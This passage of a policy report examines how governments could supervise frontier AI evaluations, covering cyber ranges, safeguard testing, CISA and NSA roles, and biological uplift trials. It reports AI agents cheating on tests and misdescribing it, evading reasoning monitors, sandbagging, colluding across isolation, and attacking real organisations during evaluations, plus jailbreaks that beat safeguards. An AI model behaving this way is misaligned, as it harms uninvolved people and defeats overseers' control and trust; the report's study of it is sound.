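Low scores are hard to interpret too. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because the target has no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed. The test also changes as vendors fix their products, so an agency that wanted to repeat it would need a copy of the version originally tested.

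The great advantage of this test is that its successes are real flaws. Astra found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor), including one in a widely used database system and another on an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the vendors. Astra also found a flaw in a common browser, but with one of the browser's main protections switched off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's machine.

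OpenAI got further with the same model. It reports that Astra built a complete browser attack, including an escape from the browser's protective sandbox, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but the targets or the effort may have differed, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. Still, an agency that received only Irregular's report might have placed Astra below the critical threshold.

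### The 32-step range

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practice attacks. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. Ball and Frazier cite this attack, which would take a person about 20 hours. Its 32 steps include mapping the network, stealing credentials and moving from one computer to the next.

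*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. The model works through a standard agent, a program that lets it run commands, read the output and choose its next move. The agent comes with a common set of hacking tools, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, so an attempt that fails halfway still shows how far the model got.

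In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, with an average of 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, AISI added GLM-5.2, the strongest model it had tested whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

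The rise from three to six successes could be partly luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

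A three-in-ten success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. That figure assumes that failures have no consequences, as on AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, defenders might remove the intruder after the first failed attempt. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and says it will build ranges with active defences.

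A failure on a range can also mislead. When the first Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the result provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack a power station. Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens, so an evaluator that stopped at 10 million to save money could greatly underestimate its ability.

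At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an agency could run ten attempts for less than $1,000 in model fees. The expensive parts of an evaluation are building the range and having experts read the records.

Someone has to read the test transcripts, because a captured flag may show only that the model found a shortcut. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the evaluation software. The Decoder reports that the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about it is unreliable, because they often did not admit to the behaviour or described it as allowed. Reading their written reasoning helps only partly, and OpenAI found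 that Astra-class models could evade monitors of that reasoning when testers instructed them to. AISI uses an automated monitor and manual review, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

More recently, Astra averaged a 59 percent success rate on Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios, compared with 27 percent for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten.

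### Testing the safeguards

Evaluators usually measure capability with the developer's filters switched off. In a safeguard test, they switch the filters on and measure how much effort it takes to get harmful help. They record which requests succeed, how long the red-teamers took, and whether one trick works on many requests.

When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. In February 2026, AISI introduced a far more sophisticated method, an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests) even on the best-defended systems. An evaluator relying on a few human red-teamers could easily have given those systems a passing result.

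Testers who break a safeguard prove that it has a hole, but one may still exist if they fail to find it. Their result applies only to the version of the safeguards they tested, which the developer may change the following week. It also does not apply to a stolen model, since a thief can run the model without the developer's filters. People who download an open-weight model can often remove its refusals too, so an evaluator should judge such a model mainly by what it can do without safeguards.

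Safeguards against misuse by users do not cover the risk that a model takes harmful action without instructions. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, its published account of the model's testing, that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. A model can apparently behave better in everyday work and worse in a hacking exercise, so a developer's average across everyday tasks is a poor substitute for a specialised test.

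### What CISA could contribute

Since 2021 CISA has kept a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers have used. CISA could use it to direct evaluators towards the kinds of product that criminals and foreign governments attack. But the listed flaws would make weak test questions, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

CISA also coordinates disclosure. When a researcher reports a flaw, CISA can contact the vendor, help arrange a fix and publish a warning. If the vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it. A licensed evaluator testing real software will keep finding zero-days like Astra's, and CISA already has a process for getting them fixed. But the volume could be a problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that open-source projects have struggled with a flood of AI-generated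 bug reports.

AISI's ranges lack defenders, and CISA's assessments could help address this. CISA scans the networks of utilities, hospitals and local governments that sign up, and its red teams break into organisations that ask them to. Its staff therefore know which alarms a typical water company has and how quickly anyone responds. They could use that knowledge to specify a realistic range and judge whether a model that completes it is as dangerous as a lone criminal or an experienced state group. Government systems could also serve as targets. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems.

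Incident data could help show whether test scores predict harm. Sceptics object, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. The reason might be good safeguards, slow attackers or tests that exaggerate the danger. CISA is better placed than an evaluator to find out, because it receives reports from victims. It has already acted on one effect of AI. In June 2026, ExecutiveGov reports, it ordered civilian agencies to prioritise software patches by risk, because AI is shortening the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

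CISA has published the view that AI testing is a kind of software testing. *CISA Says Software TEVV Can Be Used for AI System Evaluation* (Edwards, 2024) summarises a blog post by two CISA officials, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, who place AI red-teaming within software testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). They argue that AI evaluators should build on decades of proven TEVV methods while developing new tools and benchmarks for the details.

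Much of this is sensible, since several failures in recent AI evaluations were ordinary testing failures, such as an unsolvable task or a record that nobody checked. The view fits capability testing less well. A software tester usually checks whether a product meets a specification, but an evaluator looks for the upper limit of what a model can do, which depends on the budget, the tools and the user's skill. A valid and reliable procedure can still produce a false pass if it allows too few tokens.

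CISA has little experience finding that limit. CAISI has the agreements with developers and has run the main federal tests. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's o1 (method described in US AISI, 2024), and in July 2026 it joined the British institute in assessing the Chinese model Kimi K3. Edwards describes CISA's contribution as mainly supporting security tests of AI systems after deployment and helping NIST write standards. CISA also doesn't license the private companies that test ordinary computer networks, so it would have to learn how to license evaluators and how to evaluate models at the same time.

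Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the Commerce Department's office license organisations to audit large developers. The office would receive $300 million over three years and could pay technical experts above normal government rates. CISA's role would be to award security grants to open-source developers.

### CISA's staff and budget

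The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its workforce and that the administration had also forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. CISA had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump took office in January 2025. Supervising evaluators would require someone senior enough to refuse a licence to a well-connected company, and an acting director is in a weak position to do that.

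The White House proposed cutting a further $700 million from CISA's budget, but Senate appropriators want to increase it. Their proposal for fiscal year 2027, released on 12 November, would give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk. If both proposals start from the 2026 budget, they are nearly $780 million apart.

The Senate proposal includes more than $60 million to hire for critical positions. It also sets aside at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests and red-teaming to help civilian agencies secure their own use of AI and defend against AI-assisted attacks. This money would not fund tests of a developer's unreleased model, though some of the people it funds could learn skills that a supervisor needs.

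Republicans on the House homeland security committee introduced four bills in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The most relevant, Representative Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act, would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and companies. This is the quickest way to get people who understand elicitation. But some of them would have worked for the developers or evaluators under supervision, and might do so again, so the programme would need firm rules on conflicts of interest.

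Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, determine their causes and recommend changes. It could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability. These limits might encourage companies to speak openly, which matters if an evaluator has to explain how its own test went wrong. But the board would need a majority vote to open a case, and it might not count a failed attack as a major incident.

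The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help civilian agencies monitor and control the AI agents on their own networks. The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology sector, which the department would carry out through CISA. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none of the four bills would give CISA access to unreleased models or let it license evaluators.

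### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Cyber evaluators give a model hacking tools, a difficult goal and weakened safeguards. In 2026 this repeatedly led to attacks on people who had nothing to do with the test.

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

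On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case at the institute in the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

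None of the agents broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain their behavior.

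According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes AISI's explanation that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet. A human security tester would understand that a list of permitted targets excludes all others. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to respect human intentions, did not need to be told this either.

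AISI bears most of the responsibility for the set-up, since it designed the test and accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. The developers are responsible for how their models behave when a task is hard and the rules are incomplete. AISI also had an earlier warning, which it described in a post dated 21 July. In a test that was again impossible because of a configuration mistake, a model had used the open internet to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI secured those systems further, but four days later agents with open internet access began the actions that led to the incident.

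AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped all runs within an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access, and it is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is auditing past evaluations and plans to have METR review the incident. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October and a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October. In August, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

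### What a supervisor would have to inspect

A supervisor that read only the final report would have missed the causes of these incidents. Before a test, its inspectors would need to see what the test machines can reach, which of the developer's filters are off, and the exact instructions given to the model. They should ask for proof that the task has a legitimate solution, such as a record of a person solving it. Someone with the power to stop the test should watch it as it runs. AISI caught its incident within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier.

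Afterwards, inspectors would check the records of a sample of runs, including failed ones, for cheating and weak elicitation. They would compare the tested version of the model with the one on sale, since a newer version of Mythos Preview gave markedly different results under the same name. They would also need a log of every flaw found in real software and when the evaluator told the vendor about it. Failed attempts by a model to leave the test environment should also be reported to the supervisor, because they are the best warning that a later attempt could succeed.

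The evaluator's security matters as much as the security of the test. Someone who broke into an evaluator's systems could get access to an unreleased model with its filters off and to a list of unrepaired flaws. A 2026 report by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for RUSI, a British defence think tank, found no common framework for how outside evaluators get access to models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Containment is an obvious candidate for a condition of an evaluator's licence.

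CISA is well suited to checking network rules, access logs and monitoring because its assessors already do similar work for utilities and hospitals. Judging whether another 50 million tokens would have changed a result is unlike their existing work.

### CISA or the National Security Agency

The main alternative to CISA is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409 already lets the NSA's director decide which models exceed the cyber threshold, and the American AI Security Act, a November 2026 House bill, would assign compulsory reviews to the agency.

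The NSA's strongest qualification is its knowledge of how foreign governments attack, including methods that no victim has discovered. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the bill, said at an event in November that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. The NSA has also kept more of its staff. The Brennan Center found in June that the agency had largely escaped steep cuts, though it had suffered a political purge of its leadership in 2025.

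The clearance argument is weaker against a supervised evaluator than against one working alone, because cleared officials, including some CISA staff, can interpret the supervised evaluator's results. But a test built entirely from public information could miss a model's skill at the methods that worry the NSA, and CISA could not fix that without the NSA's help.

Secrecy lowers the quality of the testing. AISI publishes its number of attempts, token budgets and average scores without publishing instructions for an attack, so outsiders can see, for example, that three successes in ten attempts is a small sample. It also disclosed an incident of its own. An intelligence agency might publish such information too, but its habits and much of the law governing it favor secrecy. Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA largely in private, whereas CISA's officials testify in public to committees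 that also hear from the companies and local governments CISA serves.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest that CISA mostly lacks. It uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets, and the government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw to the vendor or keep it for its own use. An evaluator testing models on real software will regularly find new flaws. If these went first to the NSA, vendors and foreign customers would reasonably suspect that it was keeping some of them. CISA's job is to get flaws repaired, so reporting to it would raise fewer doubts.

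Britain divides the work between civilian and intelligence agencies. AISI, which is part of the science ministry, publishes its results and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In a similar American arrangement, CISA would license evaluators, inspect their tests and handle the flaws they find, while the NSA would supply classified targets and check a few results against what it knows.

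CISA is the more open and accountable supervisor, but as of late 2026 it lacks the staff that the NSA has. If Congress wanted mandatory reviews within a few months, the NSA could probably start sooner. Choosing CISA makes sense only if it has a confirmed director, money for AI testers, and a legal right to see the models.

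## Biological-risk evaluation under the health agencies

Evaluators cannot measure risk by having volunteers try to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, from exam questions to harmless laboratory work. Each substitute leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do. The federal health agencies understand these missing parts well but have little experience testing AI models.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

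The easiest test to run is a set of exam questions with fixed answers. An evaluator can give it to every new model within hours and compare the scores. A low score is reassuring only if the model gave its best answers, and evaluators can no longer safely assume that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A high score shows that the model knows a lot of biology, but not that it would provide uplift.

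Troubleshooting questions are closer to real work. Each describes a failed experiment and asks how to fix it, a skill biologists mostly learn at the bench. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the evaluator SecureBio, has 322 such questions. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22 percent for experts, 28 percent for novices using models, and 55 to 61 percent for the latest models working alone.

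Some of the models tested alone were newer than those the novices used, which explains part of the gap between the novices and the models alone. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found that models from mid-2025 often beat novices who were using models from the same period, so the novices were not getting the models' best work. A model's score when tested alone can therefore overstate what an untrained person would gain from it.

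Computer tasks require a model to produce a finished piece of work instead of an answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes tests in which models use protein-design software or program laboratory robots. Success shows that a model can do the work rather than just recognise a correct description of it. But the evaluator usually checks a design against a known answer or a computer prediction, so the test does not establish that the design would function if somebody made it.

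Zhang and colleagues measured uplift directly by giving 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and some participants had experience in evaluating models, so the accuracy gain may not hold for novices in general. More worryingly, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

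In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model for hours and follow up on whatever looks dangerous. They can find abilities that nobody thought to write a test question about, and they notice when a plausible answer is wrong. But these exercises usually have no comparison group, and the experts bring their own knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much the model added. For example, a virologist who gets a working plan from a model might have written most of it unaided.

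A controlled trial solves that problem with a comparison group. Some trials ask participants only for written plans, which is quicker and safer. Others have them work in a laboratory, where they must handle cells and equipment and lose a week if they follow a wrong answer that sounds confident. Laboratory trials give the best evidence of uplift, but Marshall and colleagues call uplift studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

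Developers combine these methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists seven sets of biology tasks, an uplift trial, expert red-teaming and a separate red-teaming exercise with CAISI.

Safeguards need a separate test, such as BioTIER, which contains 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from an ordinary user and answer the other 144. Scoring both kinds matters because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless to biologists. The scores can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to 57 percent in early November. A supervising agency would therefore have to repeat safeguard tests while a model is on sale.

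### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology.

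Every participant received four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 people, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a type not known to cause disease. Together, the tasks imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

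The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

The model group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. The model group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

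Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit. This is the trial's most informative estimate of uplift, but it is less reliable than an estimate from an analysis planned in advance, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect.

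The trial was too small because almost everyone expected more people to succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. Both sets of estimates were too high, and both implied that models would more than double the success rate. An agency that set a risk threshold by polling experts could make the same mistake.

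At the success rates observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

The most important question for 2026 models is why the novices got so little help. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The other is that the models were wrong, often producing incorrect DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. A later SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that incorrect advice was frequent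 and that a lack of manual skill was not the only barrier.

A better model would help only a little if manual skill was the main obstacle, but uplift could rise quickly as models improve if the main obstacle was wrong advice. The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They did not test experts, or novices with much practice using models. The trial also left out steps that would make a real attack harder, including acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one process.

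No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a trial every six months, since rigorous studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and identifies skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. A health agency could fund these trials on its own schedule. Private evaluators would then run quicker tests before each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. This check is needed because the two studies of mid-2025 models found a benefit of about 4.2 times on computer tasks but 1.4 times in the laboratory.

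### What developers conclude about their 2026 models

Developers have strengthened their safeguards without proof that novices can make weapons with AI. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out their models giving meaningful help to people with little scientific training. This is compatible with the Active Site trial, which neither demonstrated nor ruled out a large benefit.

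Anthropic uses two capability levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it is uncertain about this. Its hardest decision was in June 2026, when it judged that Mythos 5 remained below CB-2 but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

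OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck, one level below its "Critical" rating for cyber. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each company chose its own thresholds and tests, so an agency could not use these labels to tell which model is more dangerous.

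The newer evidence behind these decisions comes mostly from written work. In a virology trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial digest of the system card. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the most capable set-up. This is a large improvement in the written plans. A plan with four critical failures would still not work, but a trained biologist might spot and correct some of them.

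Trained users are also a practical concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A programme that tested only novices would miss such users. GovAI recommends that researchers pilot trials of expert uplift now, because these trials will be harder to design than novice trials.

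### Which outcomes to test first

An evaluator could test for hundreds of harmful biological abilities. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advises CAISI to start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, ranking them by severity with pandemics at the top. Under this approach, CAISI would next identify the abilities that would lead to those outcomes, then write tests for those abilities.

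Her argument is partly about cost. Developers already run long lists of biological tests, and a government office that copied them would spend much of its budget on lesser dangers. The order of work also guards against the common temptation to test whatever is easy to score. A model's ability to recite facts about a toxin is easy to score but has little to do with pandemics, since toxins do not spread from person to person.

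The weakness of this approach is that it gives low priority to attacks that could kill hundreds of people. A poisoning on that scale would be a national disaster and is probably easier to cause than a pandemic. An agency could reasonably start with pandemic risks and keep a smaller set of tests for other biological risks. Setting those priorities is a political choice about how to weigh the number of possible deaths against their probability.

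Hopkins also distinguishes general language models from specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein data. General models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, for which vaccines or treatments may exist. Specialised models might help a skilled user create something worse than any known pathogen. She thinks few specialised models are powerful enough to need a government evaluation, but that size is a poor guide to which ones do. Evo 2, the largest specialised model when she wrote, is smaller than the leading language models, but its biological training data may give it more concerning abilities.

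A language model can now operate a biological model, so an evaluator that tested each alone could miss what they can do together.

### Agents that are on no list

The US government controls dangerous pathogens mainly through a list. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Agriculture Department run, regulates who may possess, use or transfer roughly 60 "select agents", meaning viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A list suits laboratory inspection because an inspector can compare a freezer's contents with the register.

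AI tests could also be built around a list of agents, as Hadfield and Clark's sample licensing principle does with CDC's classes of toxins. An evaluator would check whether the model helps with each agent on the list. The results would be easy to explain and repeat, but the tests would not cover organisms that do not exist yet.

AI can already design simple viruses. Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses cannot infect people. Designing a human pathogen would be much harder, but the experiment shows why checking against a list of names is not enough.

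The rules do cover some engineered organisms, including genetically modified forms of listed agents. In 2021 CDC also added laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 to the list. But officials can list only agents that someone has already thought of. By law they must review the list at least every two years, while developers release new AI models every few months.

The same law contains a better basis for testing in its criteria for listing an agent. The health secretary must consider the agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, how it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines work against it. An evaluator could apply those criteria to a model's abilities instead of to organisms, and test whether the model helps a user make a pathogen more contagious or harder to treat, regardless of which pathogen it is. This fits Hopkins's advice to start from outcomes.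 BioTIER takes a similar approach. It labels prompts that concern a select agent, but many of its hazardous prompts name no organism.

Testing by ability is also difficult because nobody can safely make the designed pathogen to check whether the model was right, so evaluators have to use harmless organisms or computer predictions. Success with a virus that infects bacteria does not prove that the same method would work on a human virus, and failure may only mean that the substitute was poor. Experts would have to judge how much the substitute reveals, and a supervising agency should ask them to write down their reasons before they see the result.

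### Who knows what in the health agencies

No single health agency has all the knowledge a supervisor would need. The Energy Department's laboratories, which are outside HHS, have some of the most relevant skills.

| Body | Existing work | Most useful role in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| CDC and the Agriculture Department | Select agent inspections, outbreak investigation | Judging which abilities are dangerous, inspecting evaluators' laboratories |
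| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) | Emergency planning, medical stockpiles, guidance on screening DNA orders | Ranking outcomes by how well the country could respond |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Funding research, advising on risky experiments | Designing trials, finding specialist reviewers |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reviewing companies' evidence, supervising outside reviewers | Licensing and auditing evaluators |
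| Energy Department laboratories | Weapons science, biology, large-scale computing, classified work | Running sensitive tests, checking evaluators' results |

The Select Agent Program is the closest HHS comes to policing biological weapons risks. Its inspectors visit more than 200 registered laboratories and other organisations to check containment, inventories, training and access, while the FBI screens people who will handle the agents. The inspectors' skills would apply directly to inspecting an evaluator that runs laboratory trials, but not to judging how well it elicits an AI model's capabilities.

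In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme was not structurally distinct from some of the laboratories it oversaw, because CDC and the Agriculture Department ran both the programme and those laboratories. An agency that both tested AI models and supervised private testers would have a similar conflict of interest.

HHS would probably have to borrow AI expertise from other agencies. When the Commerce Department launched the TRAINS Taskforce in 2024, NIH was the HHS member, while the Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories. Los Alamos, one of the ten, has since run a small laboratory pilot to measure how much an AI model helps employees with no bench experience. FDA has reviewed hundreds of medical devices that use AI, so some of its staff can read a machine-learning study critically. But they normally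 assess whether a product works as its maker claims, not what the most harmful user could do with it.

HHS has also lost many of the experts who are the reason for involving it. In March 2025 the department announced a plan to shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 employees, cutting about 3,500 jobs at FDA, 2,400 at CDC and 1,200 at NIH. It also planned to move ASPR into CDC. The department later reversed some of the dismissals, and a federal court temporarily blocked others. In April 2025 NIH halted research at its high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, one of the few civilian sites for work on the most dangerous viruses. That August, the White House dismissed CDC's Senate-confirmed director less than a month after she took office.

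Cuts on this scale do not rule out a supervisory role, since a small unit could do much of the work. But the unit would need protection from the next reorganisation and experienced biologists whom the rest of the department can spare.

Britain has chosen to build a new institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. That funding buys expertise quickly, but most of it could come from companies whose models the lab may examine.

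The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would not put HHS in charge of American evaluators either. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, want CAISI to write biosecurity standards after public comment. NIST's existing laboratory accreditation programme would then accredit private evaluators to certify developers that meet the standards. They argue that the government cannot test many models itself, and that delays would either hold up products or leave companies exposed to lawsuits. They oppose a California bill, SB 813, because developers could shop around for the most lenient certifier. A single federal standard would reduce that risk.

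Their plan keeps the AI skills and the accreditation experience in one department, but Commerce knows less than HHS about outbreaks, treatments and laboratory practice. The health agencies could supply that knowledge by helping to write the standard and reviewing the hardest cases, without issuing licences themselves.

### State health departments

State health departments are strongest after a pathogen has appeared. Their epidemiologists trace outbreaks, and their laboratories can often quickly identify the organism in a suspicious powder or a patient with a rare infection. These laboratories belong to the Laboratory Response Network, which CDC set up in 1999 with the FBI and the Association of Public Health Laboratories.

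Little of this applies to an unreleased model. The evidence consists of transcripts, software and statistics, with no sample to analyse or patient to interview. State departments generally have no access to unreleased models and few staff who could test them. They also depend heavily on federal money. In March 2025 HHS moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, much of it for state and local health work, though courts stopped part of the cancellation.

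States could still improve the tests by telling federal officials which organisms their laboratories can identify within a day and which ones they would probably miss. Officials need this information to rank outcomes properly, because an ability to make something that escapes detection should rank higher on the list. States should also receive a warning when a model on sale crosses a threshold, so that hospitals and laboratories know what to watch for.

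### How FDA supervises private reviewers

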